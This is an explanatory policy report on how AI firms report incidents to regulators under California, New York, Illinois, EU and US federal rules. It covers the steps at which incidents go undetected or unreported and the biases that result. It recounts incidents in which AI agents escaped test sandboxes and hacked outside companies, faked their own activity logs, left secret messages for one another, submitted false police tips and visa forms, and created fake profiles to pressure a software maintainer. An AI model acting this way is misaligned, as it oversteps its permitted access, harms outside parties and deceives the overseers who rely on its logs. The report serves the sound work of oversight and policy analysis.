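# Voluntary harm reports from AI firms to regulators: quality, bias and verification

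## What AI firms report to regulators, and under which rules

Governments learn about harm from artificial intelligence mostly from the companies that build it. A firm may answer a public consultation, let officials watch a supervised trial of a product, or send an email after one of its models does something it should not. The law requires a few of these reports, but for most of them the firm decides what to tell, to whom and when. A regulator who wants to use them as evidence has to work out what the firm noticed and how much of it the firm passed on.

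When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) goes where it should not, the record sits on the firm's servers, so regulators depend on the firm for it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulations and standards usually give the main job of monitoring to the firms that develop or deploy a system, and that those firms rely on the operational data they can reach. Providers screen a model's inputs and outputs as it runs, recheck flagged conversations with slower, more thorough classifiers, and review stored logs at intervals. Outsiders can't do any of this. Firms also miss incidents, and some harm is spread so thinly that only the people it affects will ever notice it. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors,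 reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Firms also have models that nobody else has. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own strongest systems, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. The article is about the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents, one of them built on an unreleased model, escaped a test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Regulators cannot observe a model that is still inside the company, and few officials understand the technology as well as the people who build it. Arnold and Llerena give this gap in knowledge as the main reason for requiring firms to report.

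The public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from AI firms, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

### The basic terms

A *self-report* is any account of harm or risk that a firm gives a regulator about its own systems. The report is *voluntary* if no law requires it. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted visa applications on the department's live website, though no statute clearly required this disclosure. A report is *mandatory* if a law requires it once an event crosses a defined threshold. For example, a developer must tell California's emergency services office if someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the theft leads to an injury.

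An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke through a control meant to prevent it. The visa episode is an example. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had set the model to fill in a practice copy of the form; when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not, as when an agent under test finds a working password for an outside company's server and a monitor ends the session before the agent logs in. Sidhu and colleagues list among their open problems where to draw the line between the two and what to count as a single event. The 20 visa applications, for example, could be one incident or twenty.

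The *reporting rate* is the share of incidents that the regulator hears about. If AI agents escaped their test environments 50 times in a year and the regulator heard of five, the rate would be 10%, but in practice nobody knows the true total. *Exposure* is the amount of use during which harm could occur, such as conversations, patients or miles driven. A chatbot that gives ten dangerous answers in a million conversations produces the same number of incidents as one that gives ten in a billion, but it gives dangerous answers a thousand times as often.

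*Selection bias* is distortion caused by systematic differences between the cases or firms seen and those not seen. For example, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test run. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anyone who ranked AI firms by their own disclosures in the meantime would have rated Google too favorably.

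### State law: California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report incidents, and only California's is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It applies to *frontier developers*, firms that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

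What a frontier developer must report is a *critical safety incident*. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any evaluation designed to draw out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

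"Catastrophic" means death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Weight theft, catastrophe and loss of control therefore all become reportable only after harm has occurred, and Arnold and Llerena complain that the government will already know about the event by then. Only the deception clause covers events before anyone is hurt, and it applies only if the firm finds that every one of its conditions holds. Often the firm cannot tell whether a model was really deceiving it, or whether the episode points to a higher risk of catastrophe, without the investigation that a report ought to trigger. This seems the most serious defect in the law as a source of evidence, because a firm acting in good faith can look at strange behaviour, conclude that one condition fails and file nothing, and the regulator never learns that there was a judgement to make.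 According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

California's deadlines are 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In urgent cases the firm must report to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both periods start when the firm discovers the incident, and that starting point matters more than the difference between 15 days and one. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. If a rule like California's had covered the event, Anthropic would probably have met the deadline.

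The report can be very short. The reporting section, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. None of these items requires the firm to hand over logs. The firm may amend the report if it learns more. Members of the public can also file reports with the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The statute also encourages, but does not require, developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier threshold.

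Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so they face no fine under it.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and notifies in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the portal for both these summaries and incident reports. The summaries may prove more informative than the incident reports, and they are officials' only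 regular source of information on systems that firms have not released. However, they cover only the assessments a firm chooses to carry out. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments, without minimum standards for those assessments, gives firms a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

Almost none of this will reach the public. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. The first report may be nearly empty, because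 hardly any known event meets the definition. There are also so few frontier developers that it will be hard to describe a single incident usefully without revealing which company was involved.

Another clause could reduce the number of reports California receives. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's, even if the federal standard doesn't require any report to California.

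New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. They differ from California's SB 53 chiefly in requiring reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Their definition of a critical safety incident is essentially California's. New York adopted this definition by amendment. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the RAISE Act tied reporting to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. The shared definition lets developers apply one test in three states and lets officials compare the reports they receive, but an event that falls outside it in one state also falls outside it in the other two. Arnold and Llerena add that some of the state laws restrict how far a state may share information from firms' internal-use assessments, which they think makes little sense when the federal government is better placed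 to act on it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties, and both cover *serious incidents*. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition covers only harm that has already happened, so it excludes near misses. Its threshold is far lower than California's, though, because one person's serious injury is enough, and so is a violation of rights in which nobody is physically hurt.

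Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk. They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine providers until August 2026.

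The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets the reporting deadlines. Firms may sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to sending a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights; 10 days for a death; and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The count starts when the firm becomes aware that its model was involved. The firm then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. These reports are more extensive than the "short and plain statement" that California requires.

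The five-day category for cybersecurity breaches arguably includes some that fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, such as a hack by an AI agent that kills nobody, breaks no infrastructure and does little damage. Fischer and Presta report that Commission guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding, and the Code binds only firms that agree to it. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, and the office judged the disclosure insufficient and began an inquiry, though it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all.

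Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. They report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but the duty has little effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules to as late as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 55 already produces reports, but regulators cannot count on a steady supply under Article 73 for some time.

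### The US federal level

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. An "SI agent" in a federal paper is an AI agent, and the new term does not imply that a system is cleverer than people. A search for "AI" alone will miss much of what agencies have issued on this subject since the order.

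No federal law obliges AI developers in general to report dangerous model behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviews the rules that might apply to some cases. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A firm that finds alarming behaviour in testing, with no data breach and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to disclose it. The rule for listed companies may soon matter more, since Anthropic filed for a public offering of its shares in October 2026.

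On the same day as the order on terminology, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this. Reports go to the board, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes reporting to the government. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said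 that AI firms should police themselves.

Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of four senior officials, issued a statement that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays Axios's account that the task force described disclosure as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but gave no enforcement mechanism or penalties. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and an official statement cannot by itself create a legal duty backed by a fine. Its leaders have since warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A firm that stays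 silent risks the administration's anger, which a company with government business may well fear, but it does not break a reporting law. Reports under the October statement are therefore voluntary, though made under political pressure.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs and a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of firms that report. Its 120-day clock runs out in mid-February 2027.

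On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for firms that train or evaluate highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) starts well before any report. Firms should build technical controls and train staff, monitor for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work, keep evidence, shut down undesired activity, and verify containment before the agents resume. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer adds that the guidance covers tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and after-action reports, and sets up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

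The agencies define a *control incident* as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits the task or maintains human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the firm. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so a tally of control incidents will leave out harm from deliberate misuse, including cases where an agent misbehaves because an attacker inserted instructions into a web page. The category is wider than hacking, since the agencies also mention agents that move physical machinery or carry out financial transactions without authorisation. A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

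These are the broadest definitions in any of the American or European instruments, and they cover most of what worried people in 2026, including the visa applications, but the document has no legal force. The agencies also leave common severity scores to future work and for now tell each firm to set its own criteria, so two firms could grade the same escape differently.

### Who reports what, to whom and by when

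The position in December 2026:

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | By when | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incidents | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; police or another fitting authority if urgent | 15 days; 24 hours if urgent | No; anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| California SB 53, internal use | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the firm's own reasonable schedule | No |
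| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours | Nothing yet; both laws start in 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Not routinely |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply | Not routinely |
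| US task force statement, October 2026 | All AI companies | Incidents involving their models | Federal government | Immediately, with no stated penalty | Only if someone discloses it |
| US key practices, October 2026 | Firms training or evaluating advanced agents | Control incidents and near misses | NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | The agencies encourage it |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Material cybersecurity incidents | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after the firm judges the incident material | Yes |

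## How an incident fails to reach the regulator

Reporting laws apply only after a firm has noticed an incident and understood what it was. Before a report can arrive, somebody has to detect the event, see that an AI system caused it, record it, decide that it is reportable and report it. Then an official has to read the report. If any of these steps fails, the regulator usually gets no sign that a report is missing.

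Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a public incident database that draws mostly on news stories: detection, attribution (recognising the harm as an AI failure), recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and a check that the report fits the database's definition. Firms' reports to regulators pass through much the same filters, except that the check against the definition comes earlier, because under a reporting law the firm decides whether an event qualifies before it sends anything.

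### The six steps

Detection often depends on whether anyone goes looking. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI explained the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began to reread the transcripts of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported a week later that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during three tests. The company had gone through more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest of these break-ins dated from April, so the evidence had gone unnoticed for about three months. Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress who had written to Anthropic about the incidents, replied that nothing in Anthropic's answer suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. In August,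 Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, through a much larger search. That search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Someone also has to recognise that an AI system was responsible. People refused a loan because of a flaw in a scoring model may not know that a model was involved, and a company whose server shows strange traffic will probably suspect a human hacker. Developers can also detect something odd without recognising it as an incident. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, as Casar summarises it, acknowledges that an internal team saw the company's models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that nobody escalated it.

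A record detailed enough to explain what happened must then survive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public databases usually lack an agent's written reasoning or browsing history, because this material is sensitive and firms do not volunteer it. The paper therefore recommends what developers should keep for investigators as well as what they should report. Logs can also be unreliable; in the OpenAI case, agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of the outside investigators' report.

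Next the firm judges whether the event is reportable. The legal definitions are so narrow that a firm can apply them honestly and still rule out nearly every event. Mengesha and colleagues complain that even the EU's definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

Even a firm that means to report may wait until it knows more. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it took a month to tell the government. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. In a separate incident, Reuters, not OpenAI, told the public that the company's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

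The regulator can still miss an incident at the last step, after a firm has reported it. OpenAI emailed its Medicare notice to a general public inbox, where a message about a government system could easily wait behind routine complaints. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one in the EU has a mandate to combine the reports sent to national authorities with those sent to the AI Office, so officials could miss a pattern that shows up only when the two sets are read together.

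### How the losses multiply

Each step has a pass rate, the share of incidents reaching that step that get through it. The reporting rate is the product of the pass rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that firms detect 80% of incidents, recognise 70% of those as AI failures, keep adequate records of 90% of what they recognise, and judge half of the recorded cases reportable and disclose them. The regulator takes up 90% of what it receives. Then

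0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.23.

Out of 1,000 incidents, firms detect 800, recognise 560, record 504 and disclose 252, and the regulator takes up 227. About 23% get through all five steps, although no single step loses more than half of the incidents that reach it.

By the same arithmetic, a law that made firms disclose every incident they had recorded would double the share that reaches the regulator, from 23% to about 45%. The regulator would still miss more than half, because firms cannot report incidents they never noticed or mistook for something else. Perfect detection alone would raise the share only to about 28%, since firms would still hold back half of what they recorded.

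The real pass rates for AI incidents at each step are unknown. Multiplying them gives the share of incidents that reach the regulator only if each rate is measured on the incidents that passed the previous step. Multiplying average rates from different firms or different kinds of harm can give the wrong answer. For example, a firm that looks hard for incidents may also be more willing to disclose them. More incidents would then reach the regulator than the averages imply, and a disproportionate share would come from that firm.

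### Which harms get through

Mengesha and colleagues name six biases that act along the funnel: visibility, detection, disclosure incentive, media salience, geography and language, and victim voice (whether the people harmed can make themselves heard). Like the losses, these biases compound at each step. If a dramatic harm passed each of five steps 90% of the time and a subtle one 60% of the time, the regulator would hear of 59% of the dramatic incidents and 8% of the subtle ones, a ratio of more than seven to one. Even if subtle incidents were five times as common, most of the reports the regulator received would be about dramatic ones.

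The harms most likely to be seen are sudden, novel and plainly caused by AI, and they happen to individual English speakers with resources and a public voice, especially in regulated industries. The paper's examples are an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and prompts a company statement, and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Harms in the middle of the range are detected and recorded but meet resistance later, such as algorithmic bias that surfaces through a lawsuit, or terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for national security. Slow, diffuse harms to poor or remote people are the least likely to be seen. The paper's hypothetical example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually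 replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

They developed this ranking for databases built on news, and it needs some adjustment for firms' reports. A developer can find a bad conversation in its own logs without a journalist's help, so press attention matters less at the start. It still matters at disclosure, because a firm has less to lose by reporting what the press already has. Some harms are also easier to see from inside the firm. After removing duplicates and general commentary from the OECD's incident database, Mengesha and colleagues found one American case of chatbot-related suicide for 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm for 2025. Using figures that OpenAI had published voluntarily, they estimated that chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million American conversations in 2024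 and 4 million in 2025. The two counts measure different things, since most such conversations presumably don't end in injury, but nobody outside the company could have produced the second one without its data.

### Six incidents and their dates

These incidents came to light between July and October 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when | Who heard, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
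| Agents built on OpenAI models hack Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July; OpenAI traced it to its own test by 21 July | The public, from Hugging Face on 16 July and from OpenAI on 21 July |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems during tests | From April | Anthropic, after 23 July | The public, 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems during a test | January | Anthropic, August | The public, 9 September |
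| Claude takes unauthorised actions online during a UK government test | July | UK AI Security Institute, by 4 August | The public, 4 August |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic, late September | The police, early October |
| Claude files 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, by 9 October | The State Department, the White House and the public, by 9 October |

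In the Anthropic test incidents and the police tip, most of the delay came before discovery. The April break-in went unnoticed for about three months and the January one for seven. Anthropic published the April break-in within a week of starting its review. Statutory deadlines start at discovery, so they would have shortened only the time between discovery and reporting.

Late discovery also distorts trends. Suppose a firm has ten incidents every month and discovers each month's incidents over the next five months, two per month. At the end of November, its records would show ten incidents for June, eight for July, six for August, four for September, two for October and none for November. The firm would appear to be getting safer although its incident rate had not changed. Anyone plotting incidents by the month they happened should expect the most recent months to look too good.

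Plotting incidents by publication date misrepresents when they happened. Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had disclosed a breach, and it found break-ins dating back to January. The cluster of announcements in the summer of 2026 therefore at least partly reflects a burst of searching, and is weak evidence of a sudden rise in incidents.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, the victim, discovered this incident first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and that staff had analysed the attack largely with their own AI. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI's security team had also noticed anomalous activity on its own side, but Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies' teams made contact.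 According to The Decoder, at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its models had carried out the hack, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

Both companies had detected something but neither had the whole picture, so the weak point was attribution. Hugging Face, an AI company, had the skill to work out that an agent was attacking it. A hospital or a small shop might have recorded an ordinary hack, or nothing, and tracing the attack to its source would then have depended entirely on OpenAI. OpenAI had missed an earlier chance when its team saw the messages in late May, and that failure has had little outside scrutiny. Mission Local reports that the investigators OpenAI let in, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess how well the company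 had investigated and remedied the incident.

The next decision was whether the event was reportable in California. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

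Arnold and Llerena had tested this in July. Nobody had died or suffered injury, so three of the law's four categories dropped out at once. That left the deception category, and they took its conditions one at a time:

- *The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls.* Possibly. The agents got past restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available to finish the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
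- *This happened outside an evaluation designed to draw out the behaviour.* Arguably yes. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but it had designed it to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- *The episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.* This is the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking ability does raise the potential consequences of what an agent does, but so do most improvements in capability, and an episode with limited financial loss and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

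Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was unclear whether the law applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill.

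The evidence on the first condition became stronger after the deadline. In late August METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their logs. That looks much more like deception than anything the public knew in July. OpenAI knew by 21 July at the latest that the agents were its own, so California's 15 days would have run out by 5 August, about three weeks before the investigators published. OpenAI may have known more than outsiders did, but a firm deciding in good faith within the deadline could easily have reached a different answer from one deciding a month later.

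OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, although it was doubtful that it had to, and a spokesperson said that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The incident fell below the reporting threshold in California, OpenAI's home state, but the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reported. The state could sue because the breach was already public, and Hugging Face had been the first to disclose it.

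### The visa applications and the police tip

In two other cases, only Anthropic could see what had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The website was the State Department's visa site. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports 20 applications, one in May and nineteen in August, none of which the department had processed when they were discovered.

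The gap between May and August suggests that detection was the step that failed. If Anthropic had noticed the first application when the model sent it, it might have prevented the other nineteen. Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government once it had found them, but a firm less willing to embarrass itself could have found them and not reported them. At the time, even the voluntary federal guidance on control incidents did not exist.

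Anthropic also told the public less than it told officials. It briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, including some state and local ones. In public, it left out the organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. The company presents the cases as examples, so readers cannot use them to calculate how often such incidents happen. It also says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, which may well be right but is the company's own judgement.

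In July, a Claude model running a test that involved interacting with randomly chosen websites reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information about unsolved killings. It submitted an invented tip about a homicide and presented itself as someone who might know about the case, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Police and Anthropic both confirmed the submission to the news agency that wrote ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police complained of a two-month delay, which ran from the submission rather than from Anthropic's discovery of it.

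A detective reading such a tip has little reason to suspect a machine, because people also send false and mistaken tips. The police could have spent time on the lead without learning where it came from. Only Anthropic could trace the tip to its model, and only if someone there checked what the model had typed into an outside website. Hoefer says that at least three clocks were running in this episode. A regulator should ask for separate dates for the event, its detection and the notice, because a report that gives only the last two can make a firm that was slow to detect the event look prompt.

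### The UK AI Security Institute's test

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests in July. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In the worst case, which Casar describes in an earlier letter to Anthropic, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project.

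The institute found the problem because it ran the test and could see what the agents did. It published the result without waiting for the developer to decide whether the event was reportable. Most outside testers are not government bodies. Google's Gemini hacks also happened in an outside lab's test, and the public heard of them much later. If a private contractor had run the British test under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic might have decided whether to disclose the result.

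Outside testers can also miss incidents. The three break-ins that Anthropic announced on 30 July happened in tests run with a partner firm, Irregular, and the earliest went unnoticed for about three months. Casar asked whether anyone at either company had seen unusual activity before 23 July, whether the test environments kept network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. He wrote in September that Anthropic had not answered.

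A regulator who counted only the incidents in Anthropic's assessment of 9 September would also miss the British case. The assessment covers four incidents and leaves out the institute's, because Anthropic planned to analyse those transcripts separately.

### Why firms that look harder appear more dangerous

If two firms each have 100 incidents, the number of reports they send can still differ widely. A careful firm that detects 90% of its incidents and reports 90% of those sends the regulator 81 reports. A careless firm that detects 30% and reports 30% of those sends nine. Judged by report counts alone, the careful firm looks nine times as dangerous. Even if the careless firm had 800 incidents, it would send only 72 reports and still look safer.

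In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. KQED cautioned that month that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers did not show that they had had no incidents. Within months, Meta had publicised incidents of its own and Google had confirmed the Gemini hacks. A ranking based on July's disclosures would have counted both companies as safe because they had not yet disclosed any incidents.

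Firms that disclose incidents face consequences they might have avoided by staying silent. Arnold and Llerena expect that, as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, firms that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Casar wrote to Anthropic demanding logs and explanations about incidents the company had found and announced itself. OpenAI published a technical report and let outside investigators in, and now faces a lawsuit in California and an inquiry in Brussels. OpenAI's case is a weaker example, because its agents hacked another company, which had already made the attack public. Anthropic's is a better one, because the break-ins might never have become known without the company's own search.

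Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count of reported incidents cannot by itself show which firm is safer, because it depends on how readily people notice and report incidents, how much they use the system, and how often each use does harm. A regulator can make a count more informative by asking how much the firm searched and what it left out. Casar asked Anthropic which time period, models and kinds of test its 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could now say that the three incidents were the only ones. On 2 September he complained that the company had not fully answered. A week later Anthropic published a fourth incident, the January break-in that it had discovered in August. If Anthropic had stopped after its first search, its public record would show one fewer break-in, and nobody outside the company would have known.

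## Asking for evidence through consultations and information requests

Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic as one member of Congress when he asked which of its tests it had searched for break-ins, and the company could legally leave his questions unanswered. Regulators often make voluntary requests too, but some can also order a firm to answer. The choice between asking and ordering largely determines who replies and what the consequences are for a bad answer.

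An open consultation asks the public to comment on a proposal. A request for information (RFI) usually comes earlier, before the agency has a proposal. The European Commission also uses the term "request for information" for demands it can back with fines, which are really information orders.

| Method | Who answers | Cost of silence | Cost of a false answer | What it tends to yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
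| Open consultation | Mostly organisations with a stake in the proposal | A lost chance to influence the rule | In the US, prosecution if the falsehood is deliberate | Arguments, citations, cost estimates |
| RFI | Anyone who sees the notice and has time | None | The same | Opinions and descriptions of good practice |
| Workshop | People the agency invites or who sign up | None | Mostly embarrassment | Shared vocabulary, known gaps, contacts |
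| Voluntary questionnaire | Firms that want others to see them answering | None, unless the organiser names those who declined | Mostly embarrassment | Accounts of company procedures under common headings |
| Information order | The firms named in it | Penalties or a court order | Fines and, in some countries, prison | Internal documents and counts, mostly confidential |

Under a general US criminal law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency risks up to five years in prison, even if the statement was voluntary. A prosecutor would have to show that the firm knew the statement was false, so a careless answer, or a true one that leaves out the worst cases, carries little legal risk for the firm.

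### Invitations that nobody has to accept

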